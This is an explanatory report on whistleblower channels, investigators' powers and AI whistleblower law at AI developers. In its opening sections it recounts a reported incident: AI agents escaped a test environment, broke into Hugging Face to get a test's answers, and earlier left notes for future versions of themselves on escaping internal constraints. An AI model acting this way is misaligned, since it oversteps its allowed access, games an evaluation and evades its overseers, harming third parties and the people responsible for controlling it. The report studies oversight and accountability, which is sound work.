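# Whistleblower Channels and Independent Investigation at AI Developers

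## Who receives disclosures, and what an investigator without subpoena power lacks

A whistleblower channel is a route for reporting danger or wrongdoing inside an organisation, with a known recipient and procedure. At AI developers, the companies that train advanced AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), these channels mostly serve employees, contractors and people who have recently left. A source is the person who makes a report, and a disclosure is what they pass on. An independent investigator is a person or body outside the developer's management that tries to establish whether the disclosure is true. Prosecutors and some regulators can force a company to produce its records, but journalists, nonprofits and outside researchers have to rely on what sources bring them, what is already public and what the developer agrees to show.

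Insiders matter because much of the evidence about an AI system's safety exists only inside the developer. Staff see test results before the company decides which to publish, and they know about incidents that never become public. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Outsiders could reconstruct much of this because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, reported it to the FBI and published a timeline covering more than 17,000 actions by the attacker.

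Hugging Face's logs could not have shown what had happened inside OpenAI beforehand. Reuters reported, partly from four people familiar with the company's training practices, that an agent had earlier left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. Earlier tests had also found disconnected monitoring systems, and evaluations produced so much data that staff sometimes struggled to keep up. Fifteen state attorneys general relied on the Reuters report when they argued, in a 3 August letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had been on notice of the risks (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026).

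Insiders can also compare a public promise with the practice. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight in its experimental testing while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Only people who were there, or who have the internal records, can say whether that assurance was true. But insiders' knowledge can be incomplete. An engineer may know one evaluation thoroughly and have no idea that another team repeated it with better safeguards.

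### The possible recipients

An employee who has seen something worrying has roughly seven places to take it.

| Recipient | Who controls it | What it can compel | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | The developer | Answers from the manager's own team | Nothing without the company's consent |
| Internal hotline | The developer, even where an outside firm answers the calls | Cooperation from current staff, if management backs it | Normally nothing; its reports go to management or a board committee |
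| Board | The directors | Company records, and answers from current staff | Whatever the directors choose, usually on lawyers' advice |
| Regulator or attorney general | A government | Documents and testimony within its legal remit, with a court's help if the company refuses | Court filings and official reports; often very little while an investigation is open |
| Support nonprofit, which finds sources legal and technical help | Its own board | Nothing | What the source agrees to and the law allows |
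| Outside evaluator | Its own management, though the developer controls its access | Nothing | What its agreement with the developer allows |
| Journalist | An editor and a publisher | Nothing | Whatever the outlet is willing to defend in court |

Recipients of disclosures who are more independent of the developer usually have less access to its records. A manager can check the logs the same day, while a reporter can publish almost anything but may never see them.

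Directors have the formal power to order management to produce records and to hire outside lawyers to review them, but in practice they learn most of what they know about a company from its executives. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who, by its account, had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers addressed an open letter to the board's members and to its safety committees. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces the reply, which came from OpenAI's research leaders, who are part of management.

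An attorney general, the chief law officer of a US state, has real power but can be frustrating to disclose to. In April 2025, ten former OpenAI employees asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the company from moving control of its technology from a nonprofit to a for-profit business. The California attorney general's office had already asked OpenAI for information but would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask AGs to block for-profit conversion of ChatGPT maker*. There are good reasons for such silence, but a source who hands over a disclosure may hear nothing until a court filing appears.

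Nonprofits have no subpoena power, but a developer may be able to subpoena them, because parties to a lawsuit can obtain subpoenas. In 2025 OpenAI, then in litigation with Elon Musk, subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. Tyler Johnston, who founded a watchdog group called The Midas Project, said that OpenAI asked for "every former employee we had spoken to and what we said to them", as Landymore reports in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered that the company was looking for conflicts of interest and ties to competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Kwon may well be right about the motive, but whatever the motive, an opponent can ask anyone who runs a channel for its log of callers.

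### What a subpoena adds

A subpoena is a legal order to produce documents or give testimony. An investigator with subpoena power can issue such orders and have a court punish people who keep refusing. A state with this power and researchers without it both looked into the same OpenAI incident in the summer of 2026, which allows an unusually clean comparison.

On 20 August 2026 Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026). It makes 16 requests, with responses due by 14 September. They cover all documents on the Hugging Face intrusion and the testing that led to it, records of any other unauthorised access by an OpenAI model, and the name of everyone at the company who has raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing.

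The instructions accompanying the requests are at least as valuable to an investigator as the requests themselves. OpenAI must preserve everything relevant. If a document no longer exists, the company has to say who destroyed it, when and why. If lawyers withhold one as privileged, they have to log its date, author, recipients and subject. Each electronic file must come with the name of the person whose files it came from, its creation and last-modified dates, and a hash value, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if the contents change. Whoever supervised the search has to swear before a notary that it was complete and that the company has concealed, falsified or altered nothing.

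OpenAI also allowed researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, and from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to examine internal records related to the hack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). They could see only what OpenAI agreed to show them. The main thing an investigator without subpoena power lacks is a court to turn to if the company refuses a request. Such an investigator may obtain excellent documents but no sworn statement that they are complete.

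Alabama, like the researchers, had incomplete information, even though it had subpoena power. OpenAI publicly told the state that it was conducting a review with external advisors and would share a technical report with the authorities afterwards (Scripps News, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*). Two days after the deadline, Katherine Robertson, the official leading the investigation, said that her office "certainly hadn't received everything that we sought" (Knowles, 2026, *Katherine Robertson*).

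Alabama's attorney general can subpoena records before suing anyone, but needs a court order to enforce the subpoena. Under the statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Alabama Statutes* (2026), the office may ask for that order if the recipient fails to obey "without lawful excuse". Under Louisiana's comparable law, the Louisiana Legislature's *RS 51:1413*, disobeying the court's order is contempt. A company can contest a demand at the court stage, and The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points to the obvious objection that none of the 16 requests mentions Alabama or its consumers.

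California Attorney General Rob Bonta served his own investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September and sued the company on 16 November for unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. According to The Vanguard USA, his complaint says OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the office several times, according to Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*. The complaint also says the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that this is OpenAI's own count of incidents, not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on any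 of these claims.

If California's account is right, researchers with no power to compel disclosure had probably seen more of OpenAI's internal records by November than the state, which had that power. But the state can also turn to the courts. Bonta wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and to make the company give up profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A lawsuit also opens discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. The Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that discovery might produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". If the parties settle first, it might produce nothing public. The researchers have no equivalent step, and a developer that regrets its openness can refuse to share its records again.

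Subpoena power is also of little use to an office that does not know what to ask for. In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face hack, a coalition of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI. *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026) lists subjects from the Wall Street Journal's report on the subpoena, including advertising, health data, minors and sycophancy (a model's habit of flattering its users), but not escaping agents. Alabama's subpoena in August, by contrast, demands all material on any instance in which an agent "left notes apparently for future versions of itself", with a footnote to Reuters. Someone with inside knowledge had told a reporter, who had no power to compel disclosure, and within a month the detail was in a subpoena. States also seem to want such information directly. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta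 Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026), which announced California's subpoena, invited anyone with information about the incident or similar ones to come forward.

Compelling a company to disclose information can also put sources at risk. Alabama's request for the name of everyone who has raised a concern has no date limit and covers any model test. The Next Web interprets it as complementing the 15 states' earlier demand that OpenAI take no adverse action against whistleblowers. That interpretation seems generous, because to comply, OpenAI would have to compile a list of its internal critics, including people who may have spoken up in confidence, and would have the list before Alabama did.

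### How the demand for outside channels arose

Much of the current interest in channels outside the company dates from the spring of 2024. At that time, OpenAI's exit agreements required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and not to reveal the promise. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The agreements went well beyond ordinary confidentiality, since a former employee could break one by criticising the company using only public information.

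Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, resigned that April and refused to sign the agreement. He expected the refusal to cost him equity worth about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. In May the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreements in Vox. Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from them, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

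On 4 June 2024 he and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees, the other two had worked at Google DeepMind, and six signed anonymously. They asked developers for four commitments:

1. To make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding pay or equity that someone has earned.
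2. To provide a verifiably anonymous process for raising such concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
3. To support a culture of open criticism, in which current and former employees may take their concerns to the public as well, so long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

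The letter goes into detail about who should receive a concern but says almost nothing about what the recipient could do next. Its independent organisation would have expertise, but the four commitments don't give it a right to see any of the developer's records. If it received an alarming report, it might have to ask the developer whether the report was true.

### The stages of a case

Suppose an engineer reports that a developer released a model without running a safety test it had promised in its published policy. At intake, the recipient records which parts the engineer saw firsthand and which the engineer heard from colleagues, checks that the matter falls within the channel's remit, and agrees with the engineer on what may be done with the information.

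Protection starts at the same moment and continues after publication. It covers the engineer's name and any detail that would let the developer work it out, such as the fact that the test had not run, if only four people knew that. It also includes preparing for retaliation, meaning dismissal or other harm because of the disclosure.

During fact-finding, the investigator looks for corroboration, which is evidence that supports the engineer's account but does not depend on the engineer. It might come from a second witness, dates in the developer's publications, or technical records such as logs, evaluation results and internal messages. Each record needs a chain of custody, which documents who held it, when, and how they kept it unaltered. The lack of subpoena power limits the investigator most at this stage, because the developer may decline to produce the record that would settle the question.

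A finding is the investigator's stated conclusion on one allegation, measured against a stated standard of proof. "The test did not run" and "executives knew that it had not run" are separate allegations and may warrant different findings. One common standard is reasonable cause, which requires less than certainty. The same phrase often describes what a source must believe to receive legal protection, where it concerns the source's state of mind. An engineer can therefore have reasonable cause to believe that the test did not run and still be wrong.

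Before publishing a report, the investigator gives those it criticises a right of reply, which is a chance to answer the specific allegations. If the developer then produces a log showing that the test did run, the investigator has to change the finding. If the finding stands, the report has to include enough evidence for readers to check it, but not enough for the developer to identify the engineer.

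## What the law protects, and whom it lets an employee tell

An engineer who finds that a promised safety test never ran could tell a supervisor, the state attorney general, a lawyer or a reporter, and the law would treat each disclosure differently. Whistleblower statutes mostly forbid employers to punish certain people for telling certain recipients about certain subjects, rather than creating a general right to speak. If the person, the recipient or the subject isn't covered, the statute doesn't protect the disclosure, however important it turns out to be.

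The United States has no single whistleblower law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that federal protections for private-sector workers generally cover specific kinds of wrongdoing, and that warnings about AI safety mostly fall outside them. For now, an employee's protection depends largely on state law.

### California's SB 53

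Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Outsiders can't always tell which companies qualify. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only OpenAI as a publicly known large frontier developer, though that is almost certainly out of date.

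The new protection belongs to a "covered employee", which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and this causes injury, death or property loss
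- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

It is not yet clear how many people the definition covers, and a court may have to decide. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a broad reading would include anyone who works on information security, because they address the risk that someone will steal the model weights. A narrow reading would include only the safety team, or part of it. The definition almost certainly excludes contractors, although developers often hire them to run safety evaluations or to attack models to find flaws.

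A covered employee can report that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack directed by a human doesn't count, whatever its scale. Hundreds of deaths at different times and through separate channels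 may not count either, because they might not arise from a single incident.

This threshold probably excludes the best-known incident so far, in which OpenAI's agents escaped its control in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face. The damage seems to have been far below $1 billion, so a safety employee who had predicted that break-in and nothing worse would have struggled to show a catastrophic risk.

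SB 53 lets a covered employee report to the attorney general, a federal authority, anyone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The law doesn't define "federal authority", so the term may not include members of Congress. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developers' own incident reports, isn't on the list.

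Large frontier developers must also provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can make anonymous disclosures. Each month the developer must tell the employee the status of its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter it must share the disclosures and responses with its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused. This makes it harder for middle managers to suppress a report. But the legislature didn't define "reasonable", so a developer could perhaps run the process through its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company. SB 53 also doesn't expressly forbid a developer to work out who sent an anonymous report, and if only the safety team may use the channel, there are few possible senders.

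An employee who sues for retaliation must first show that the disclosure more likely than not contributed to the employer's decision. The developer then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate, independent reasons. The court can award attorney's fees. It can also grant a temporary injunction, after considering how the retaliation might frighten other staff, and an appeal doesn't suspend the injunction. The Labor Commissioner can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, while the attorney general can seek up to $1 million when a large developer breaks the transparency rules.

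From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the disclosures the office has reviewed from covered employees. This may eventually show whether anyone uses the law. The report doesn't have to include disclosures from other employees, and it must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or an employee's confidentiality. If there are only a few cases, the public might learn little more than a number. The attorney general may also pass individual disclosures to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, and these disclosures are exempt from California's public records law.

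The Institute for Law & AI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene over a danger when nobody has broken a law. A covered employee might therefore make a protected disclosure to an official who can do little with it.

### "Reasonable cause to believe"

SB 53 protects a covered employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" that the information they report discloses a danger or a violation. The test is whether the employee had reasonable grounds for the belief, not whether an investigator later confirms it. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, explain the closely related reasonable-belief standard as what a reasonable person with similar expertise would believe in equivalent circumstances. An engineer who has only heard a rumour probably wouldn't meet it, but one who has compared the test logs with the published result probably would, even if it later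 emerged that another team had rerun the test and the published figure was correct.

A covered employee needs only a good-faith belief, roughly a sincere one, to use the anonymous internal process. This is a lower standard than the reasonable cause required for a retaliation claim under SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI pointed out that someone could therefore properly report an honest hunch through the anonymous channel, lose their anonymity, suffer retaliation, and have no claim under SB 53. This seems like a drafting mistake, since such a channel is most useful for early and uncertain worries.

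### The general statutes in California, New York and Illinois

Most staff at a California developer will have to rely on an older law, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which covers employees in every industry. Employees must have reasonable cause to believe that their information discloses a violation of a federal, state or local law or regulation. They can report it to a government or law-enforcement agency, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation. The attorney general must also run a hotline for reports of possible violations, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of existing law. Section 1102.5 does not cover reports of dangers that break no law.

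SB 53 made this older statute much more useful by making more of what AI developers do illegal. A large developer now breaks California law if it doesn't follow its own published safety framework, and any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. A frontier developer also may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Every employee can report these violations, and SB 53 expressly preserves that right for people outside the covered class.

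New York's general whistleblower law is broader. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it covers contractors and dangers that involve no violation, including a risk of significant harm to a single person. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Whistleblower Protections Comments* that Illinois's general statute protects a good-faith belief that an activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety".

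New York has also passed the RAISE Act, and Illinois SB 315, both aimed at frontier AI. These laws mainly impose duties on developers, so they probably help employees only indirectly. A developer that breaks one of them has broken state law, and the general statutes protect people who report that. Anyone running a channel should check the enacted text for an anti-retaliation clause before promising a source protection under either act.

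### The European Union

In the EU, the AI Act sets the duties, and the 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU rules in the areas it covers. Member states implement the Directive through their own laws. Breaches of the AI Act were due to come within the Directive's scope on 2 August 2026. Until then, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026), the Directive could cover AI-related disclosures only if they concerned product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security.

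The Directive protects anyone who learns of a breach through their work, including contractors and shareholders, and it also covers relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. The source must have had reasonable grounds, when they reported the information, to believe it was true. Sources may go to their employer or directly to an authority. Unlike the American laws, the Directive can also protect someone who goes public, broadly when the authorities have failed to act in time or when there is an imminent danger to the public interest. If the employer then dismisses the source, it has to prove it had other reasons.

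The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, opened its own reporting tool in November 2025. The tool is open to people with a professional connection to a provider of such models, including employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous while exchanging messages with officials through a secure inbox. According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), the Office confirms receipt within seven working days, decides within fourteen whether the case is within its competence, and reports on follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

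SB 53 sets no comparable deadlines for California's attorney general. But the tool only takes reports of suspected breaches of the AI Act, so it doesn't cover a danger that doesn't breach the Act. An engineer in San Francisco might be able to use the tool, but the Directive would probably be little help if they lost their job there.

### The federal bill

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide. They could report violations of federal law connected with AI, security lapses that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI, and any failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths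 for a danger to qualify. Whistleblowers would need only a reasonable belief in what they report, and could tell a regulator, a law-enforcement agency, any member of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to act.

The wording protects information about a failure to respond to a danger, so if an employee went to a regulator on the day they discovered the danger, the company might argue that it hadn't yet failed to respond and that the disclosure wasn't protected.

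Sources would complain first to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to a federal court if they had no final decision after 180 days. A successful claim would bring reinstatement, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the source into arbitration first. Ganz and Koch want such a law to mention equity explicitly. They cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, roughly half of it in equity. A remedy that covered only salary would therefore miss much of the loss.

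None of this is law yet. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a Senate shortcut that a single objection can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still described the bill as pending on 5 November. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had offered nearly identical language in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but Congress hadn't finished the defence bill by mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). If both attempts fail before this Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in the next one.

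Congress could also weaken the existing protections. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on a House proposal that would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to the office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two authors. It isn't clear whether the proposal would override SB 53's whistleblower sections as well as its safety duties. But if it overrode the duties, section 1102.5 would no longer protect employees who report violations of them.

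### Trade-secret immunity and the SEC rule

A source who keeps their job can still be sued over the documents they handed over. Since 2016, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) has reduced this risk by protecting people from criminal and civil liability under trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers documents filed under seal in a lawsuit. Employers must mention it in their confidentiality agreements. If an employer leaves it out of an employee's agreement, it can't recover extra damages or attorney's fees when it sues that employee over trade secrets.

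The federal immunity doesn't stop an employer from dismissing a source, and it doesn't excuse breaking into files the source had no right to open. It also applies only to suspected violations of law. If a covered employee sends California's attorney general a confidential document about a lawful but catastrophic risk, SB 53 protects the employee against retaliation, but the wording of the federal immunity doesn't cover the disclosure.

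The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates US financial markets. Its Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC also pays whistleblowers for useful information. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) reports that it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012.

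In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company had made employees sign agreements waiving their federal right to whistleblower payments. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024), which draws on a letter supplied by Grassley's office, reports that they asked the commissioners to investigate and to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement. An SEC spokesperson would not say whether the agency had received a submission. The complaint used securities law to challenge the exit agreements that Kokotajlo had refused to sign. Securities law already had a rule against silencing people, while no such rule existed for AI safety. The securities rule would help a source with a safety concern only if the concern were also a securities matter, for instance because the company had misled investors about a test.

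| Law | Who has protection | Subject matter | Belief required | Recipients | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | Reasonable cause | Attorney general, federal authority, supervisor, covered colleague who can investigate | Lawsuit, injunction, attorney's fees |
| Labor Code 1102.5 (California) | All employees | Violations of any law | Reasonable cause | Government agency, supervisor, colleague who can investigate | Lawsuit, damages, injunction; fine of up to $10,000 |
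| New York general law | Employees and contractors | Violations; substantial and specific danger | Reasonable belief | Supervisor or public body | Lawsuit |
| Illinois general law | Employees | Violations; substantial and specific danger | Good faith | Supervisor or government agency | Lawsuit |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Anyone with a work connection, and some relatives | Breaches of the AI Act | Reasonable grounds | Employer or authority; the public in limited cases | Set by national law; employer must justify its action |
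| Federal bill (not in force) | Employees and contractors, current and former | Federal violations, security lapses, failure to respond to danger | Reasonable belief | Regulator, law enforcement, Congress, supervisor, colleague who can act | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensation |
| 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Anyone | Trade secrets that bear on a suspected violation | Suspicion of a violation | Official or lawyer, in confidence; court, under seal | Immunity from trade-secret claims only |
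| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone who contacts the SEC | Possible securities violations | None stated | SEC staff | SEC action against whoever impedes the report |

### An engineer and a misreported test

Suppose an engineer maintains the computing cluster at a large frontier developer in San Francisco. The logs show that a new model completed a simulated cyberattack in 9 of 40 attempts, but the executives who approved its release received a summary that gave the figure as 2 of 40. The developer published nothing about the test, and its safety framework hadn't promised such a test, so let's assume nobody broke a law.

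SB 53's danger provision probably doesn't protect the engineer, who isn't responsible for safety risks. Even a member of the safety team would need reasonable cause to think that the model might, without human direction, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. Section 1102.5 doesn't apply without a suspected violation. The developer could dismiss the engineer for calling the attorney general, and neither California statute would provide a remedy.

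The engineer would have a better chance of protection at an office in New York or Illinois, where it would depend on whether releasing the model posed a substantial and specific danger. Nine successes in 40 attempts might meet that test, depending on what the attack could do outside the simulation. An engineer in Paris would need to suspect a breach of the AI Act, and there might be one if the false figure had also gone into documentation that the Act requires. The federal bill, if Congress passed it, would probably protect the engineer in any state, although the developer could argue that executives who saw the wrong number hadn't failed to respond to anything. Trade-secret immunity would require a suspected violation, and the SEC rule would apply only if the false figure had affected investors.

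Now suppose the developer also published the figure of 2 in 40 in a report on the model's catastrophic risks. That may be a materially false statement under SB 53, so the engineer can report a possible violation to the attorney general or a supervisor, and section 1102.5 protects them for doing so. The trade-secret immunity also becomes available. The developer might later show that it relied on the summary reasonably and in good faith, and so didn't violate SB 53. The engineer would still be protected, because they only needed reasonable cause to believe there was a violation.

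Before California's SB 53, an engineer who reported a company for misrepresenting evaluation results to the public would have had little more protection than one who reported misreporting within the company. In June 2025, Bullock and Arnold described a similar case, in which a company ignored an alarming cyberattack evaluation and misrepresented the results in public. They thought it "highly uncertain" that the company had acted illegally, and doubted that an employee dismissed for reporting the results would have any recourse. Three months later, SB 53 made that kind of public statement unlawful for frontier developers, but an engineer who reports misreporting that stays inside the company may still be unprotected.

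### The trade-secret objection, and nonprofit investigators

Developers' main objection concerns trade secrets. Bullock and Arnold support the federal bill but take this objection seriously. They warn that too broad a law might let disgruntled employees steal technical secrets and pass them to competitors without consequences. One internal document about a training method could be worth a great deal to a rival. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers over sensitive information, whatever the merits of that case, suggests that developers act on the concern.

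They reply that the bill protects disclosures only inside the company or to government, so an employee who gave the same document to a competitor would have no defence under it. In their comments on California policy, they also proposed a secure government office to receive AI disclosures, so that companies would have less reason to fear leaks. SB 53 partly addresses that fear by keeping covered employees' disclosures out of public records and requiring officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets before passing the disclosures on. This seems a good answer to the concern about competitors. An official can still leak or mishandle a document, but governments hold many other commercial secrets.

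This answer disadvantages everyone else who might investigate. Bullock and Arnold accept that disclosures to the media or to watchdog groups will probably go unprotected. If the engineer in the second version of the example sends the logs to the attorney general, section 1102.5 forbids the developer to retaliate. If the engineer sends them in confidence to a lawyer in order to report the suspected violation, the developer can't win a trade-secret claim over it. If the engineer sends them to a nonprofit investigator who knows far more about AI evaluations than the attorney general or the lawyer, none of these American laws clearly protects the engineer from dismissal or a lawsuit. Even Ganz and Koch, who want much stronger laws, don't recommend protecting public disclosure in the United States, because they regard such protection as unprecedented there.

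Sources may still prefer the nonprofit. AIWI's *Publications* describes a survey by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers. None of the employees of leading AI developers who responded was confident that government would understand their concerns or act on them. A unanimous result suggests a small or self-selected group, and AIWI campaigns on the issue, but the worry is reasonable because an attorney general may lack both the technical staff and a legal basis to intervene.

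A nonprofit can reduce the risk by getting the source to a lawyer before it accepts any documents. It might also have its own lawyer receive them, since 1833(b) refers to "an attorney" without requiring that the attorney represent the source. But the immunity applies only to disclosures made in confidence and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation. A nonprofit that planned from the start to publish the material would struggle to meet either condition.

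## Setting up a channel and taking in a report

A channel needs an owner before anyone can use it. The owner reads each disclosure first and decides who else sees it, so a careless or compromised owner can prevent an investigation from starting.

### Who owns the channel, and who steps aside

The legal, compliance or human resources department is usually responsible for a developer's internal channel. Lawyers are an awkward choice, since their duty is to the company. OpenAI's three-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) directed staff to take concerns to a manager, HR, the legal team or an anonymous hotline called the Integrity Line. The 13-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) puts the Compliance team in charge of the hotline and of tracking each concern. This is better, although the policy doesn't explain how independent Compliance is of Legal or of the executives.

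Anthropic put a technical person in charge of its channel. Its published policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes a version in which reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan at the time, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned that officer. A technical officer can understand a report about a botched evaluation with little explanation. But a breach of the framework tends to reflect badly on the officer who oversees it, so a cautious source might feel that most reports concern the officer.

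Meta is developing a procedure for reporting catastrophic danger and breaches of its safety framework. All reports would ultimately go to an internal governance group, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular rating of developers by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. Meta's description mentions no exception for reports about either officer.

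The safest conflict-of-interest rule excludes people by role before anybody reads the report. An intake form can include a field for the people involved, and the software can send any report that names the usual recipient to a deputy or a director instead. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns an investigator, but by then somebody has already read the report. The rule should also keep whoever approved the disputed decision out of both the investigation and the case file. An outside channel needs a similar rule for staff who used to work at the developer or own its shares, and for trustees with ties to a competitor.

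### Anonymous sources and deadlines

An anonymous letter is hard to investigate because nobody can ask the writer what they meant. A two-way system typically gives the source a case number and password, which they use to log in and read the investigator's questions. OpenAI's Integrity Line, which OpenAI (2026) dates to April 2024, lets the company exchange messages with anonymous sources. Anthropic uses reporting software from NAVEX, a compliance company. When a source first makes a report, the channel should give them a date to log back in, because they may never return if they don't know that questions are waiting.

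OpenAI now assures staff that it can't access metadata that would identify an anonymous source. The 2024 policy instead forbade personnel to try to identify anyone who reported anonymously through the hotline. That ban doesn't appear in the 2026 text. This seems like a real loss, because a manager can try to identify a source from the contents of the report, without metadata.

In 2024 OpenAI promised feedback only "as appropriate and on a case-by-case basis". It now aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and to give an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. In some types of cases, including retaliation, it may also contact the person who made the report 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation.

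However, these commitments appear in the part of the policy on misconduct. AI safety concerns have a separate procedure with no deadline. Compliance reviews the concern with subject-matter experts and tells the source when the review has ended. OpenAI describes this process as "not considered a formal investigation in nature". It is meant to check that the right people are making the decision with enough information. A safety researcher might therefore learn that the right people knew about the danger and accepted it, which could be what the researcher was worried about.

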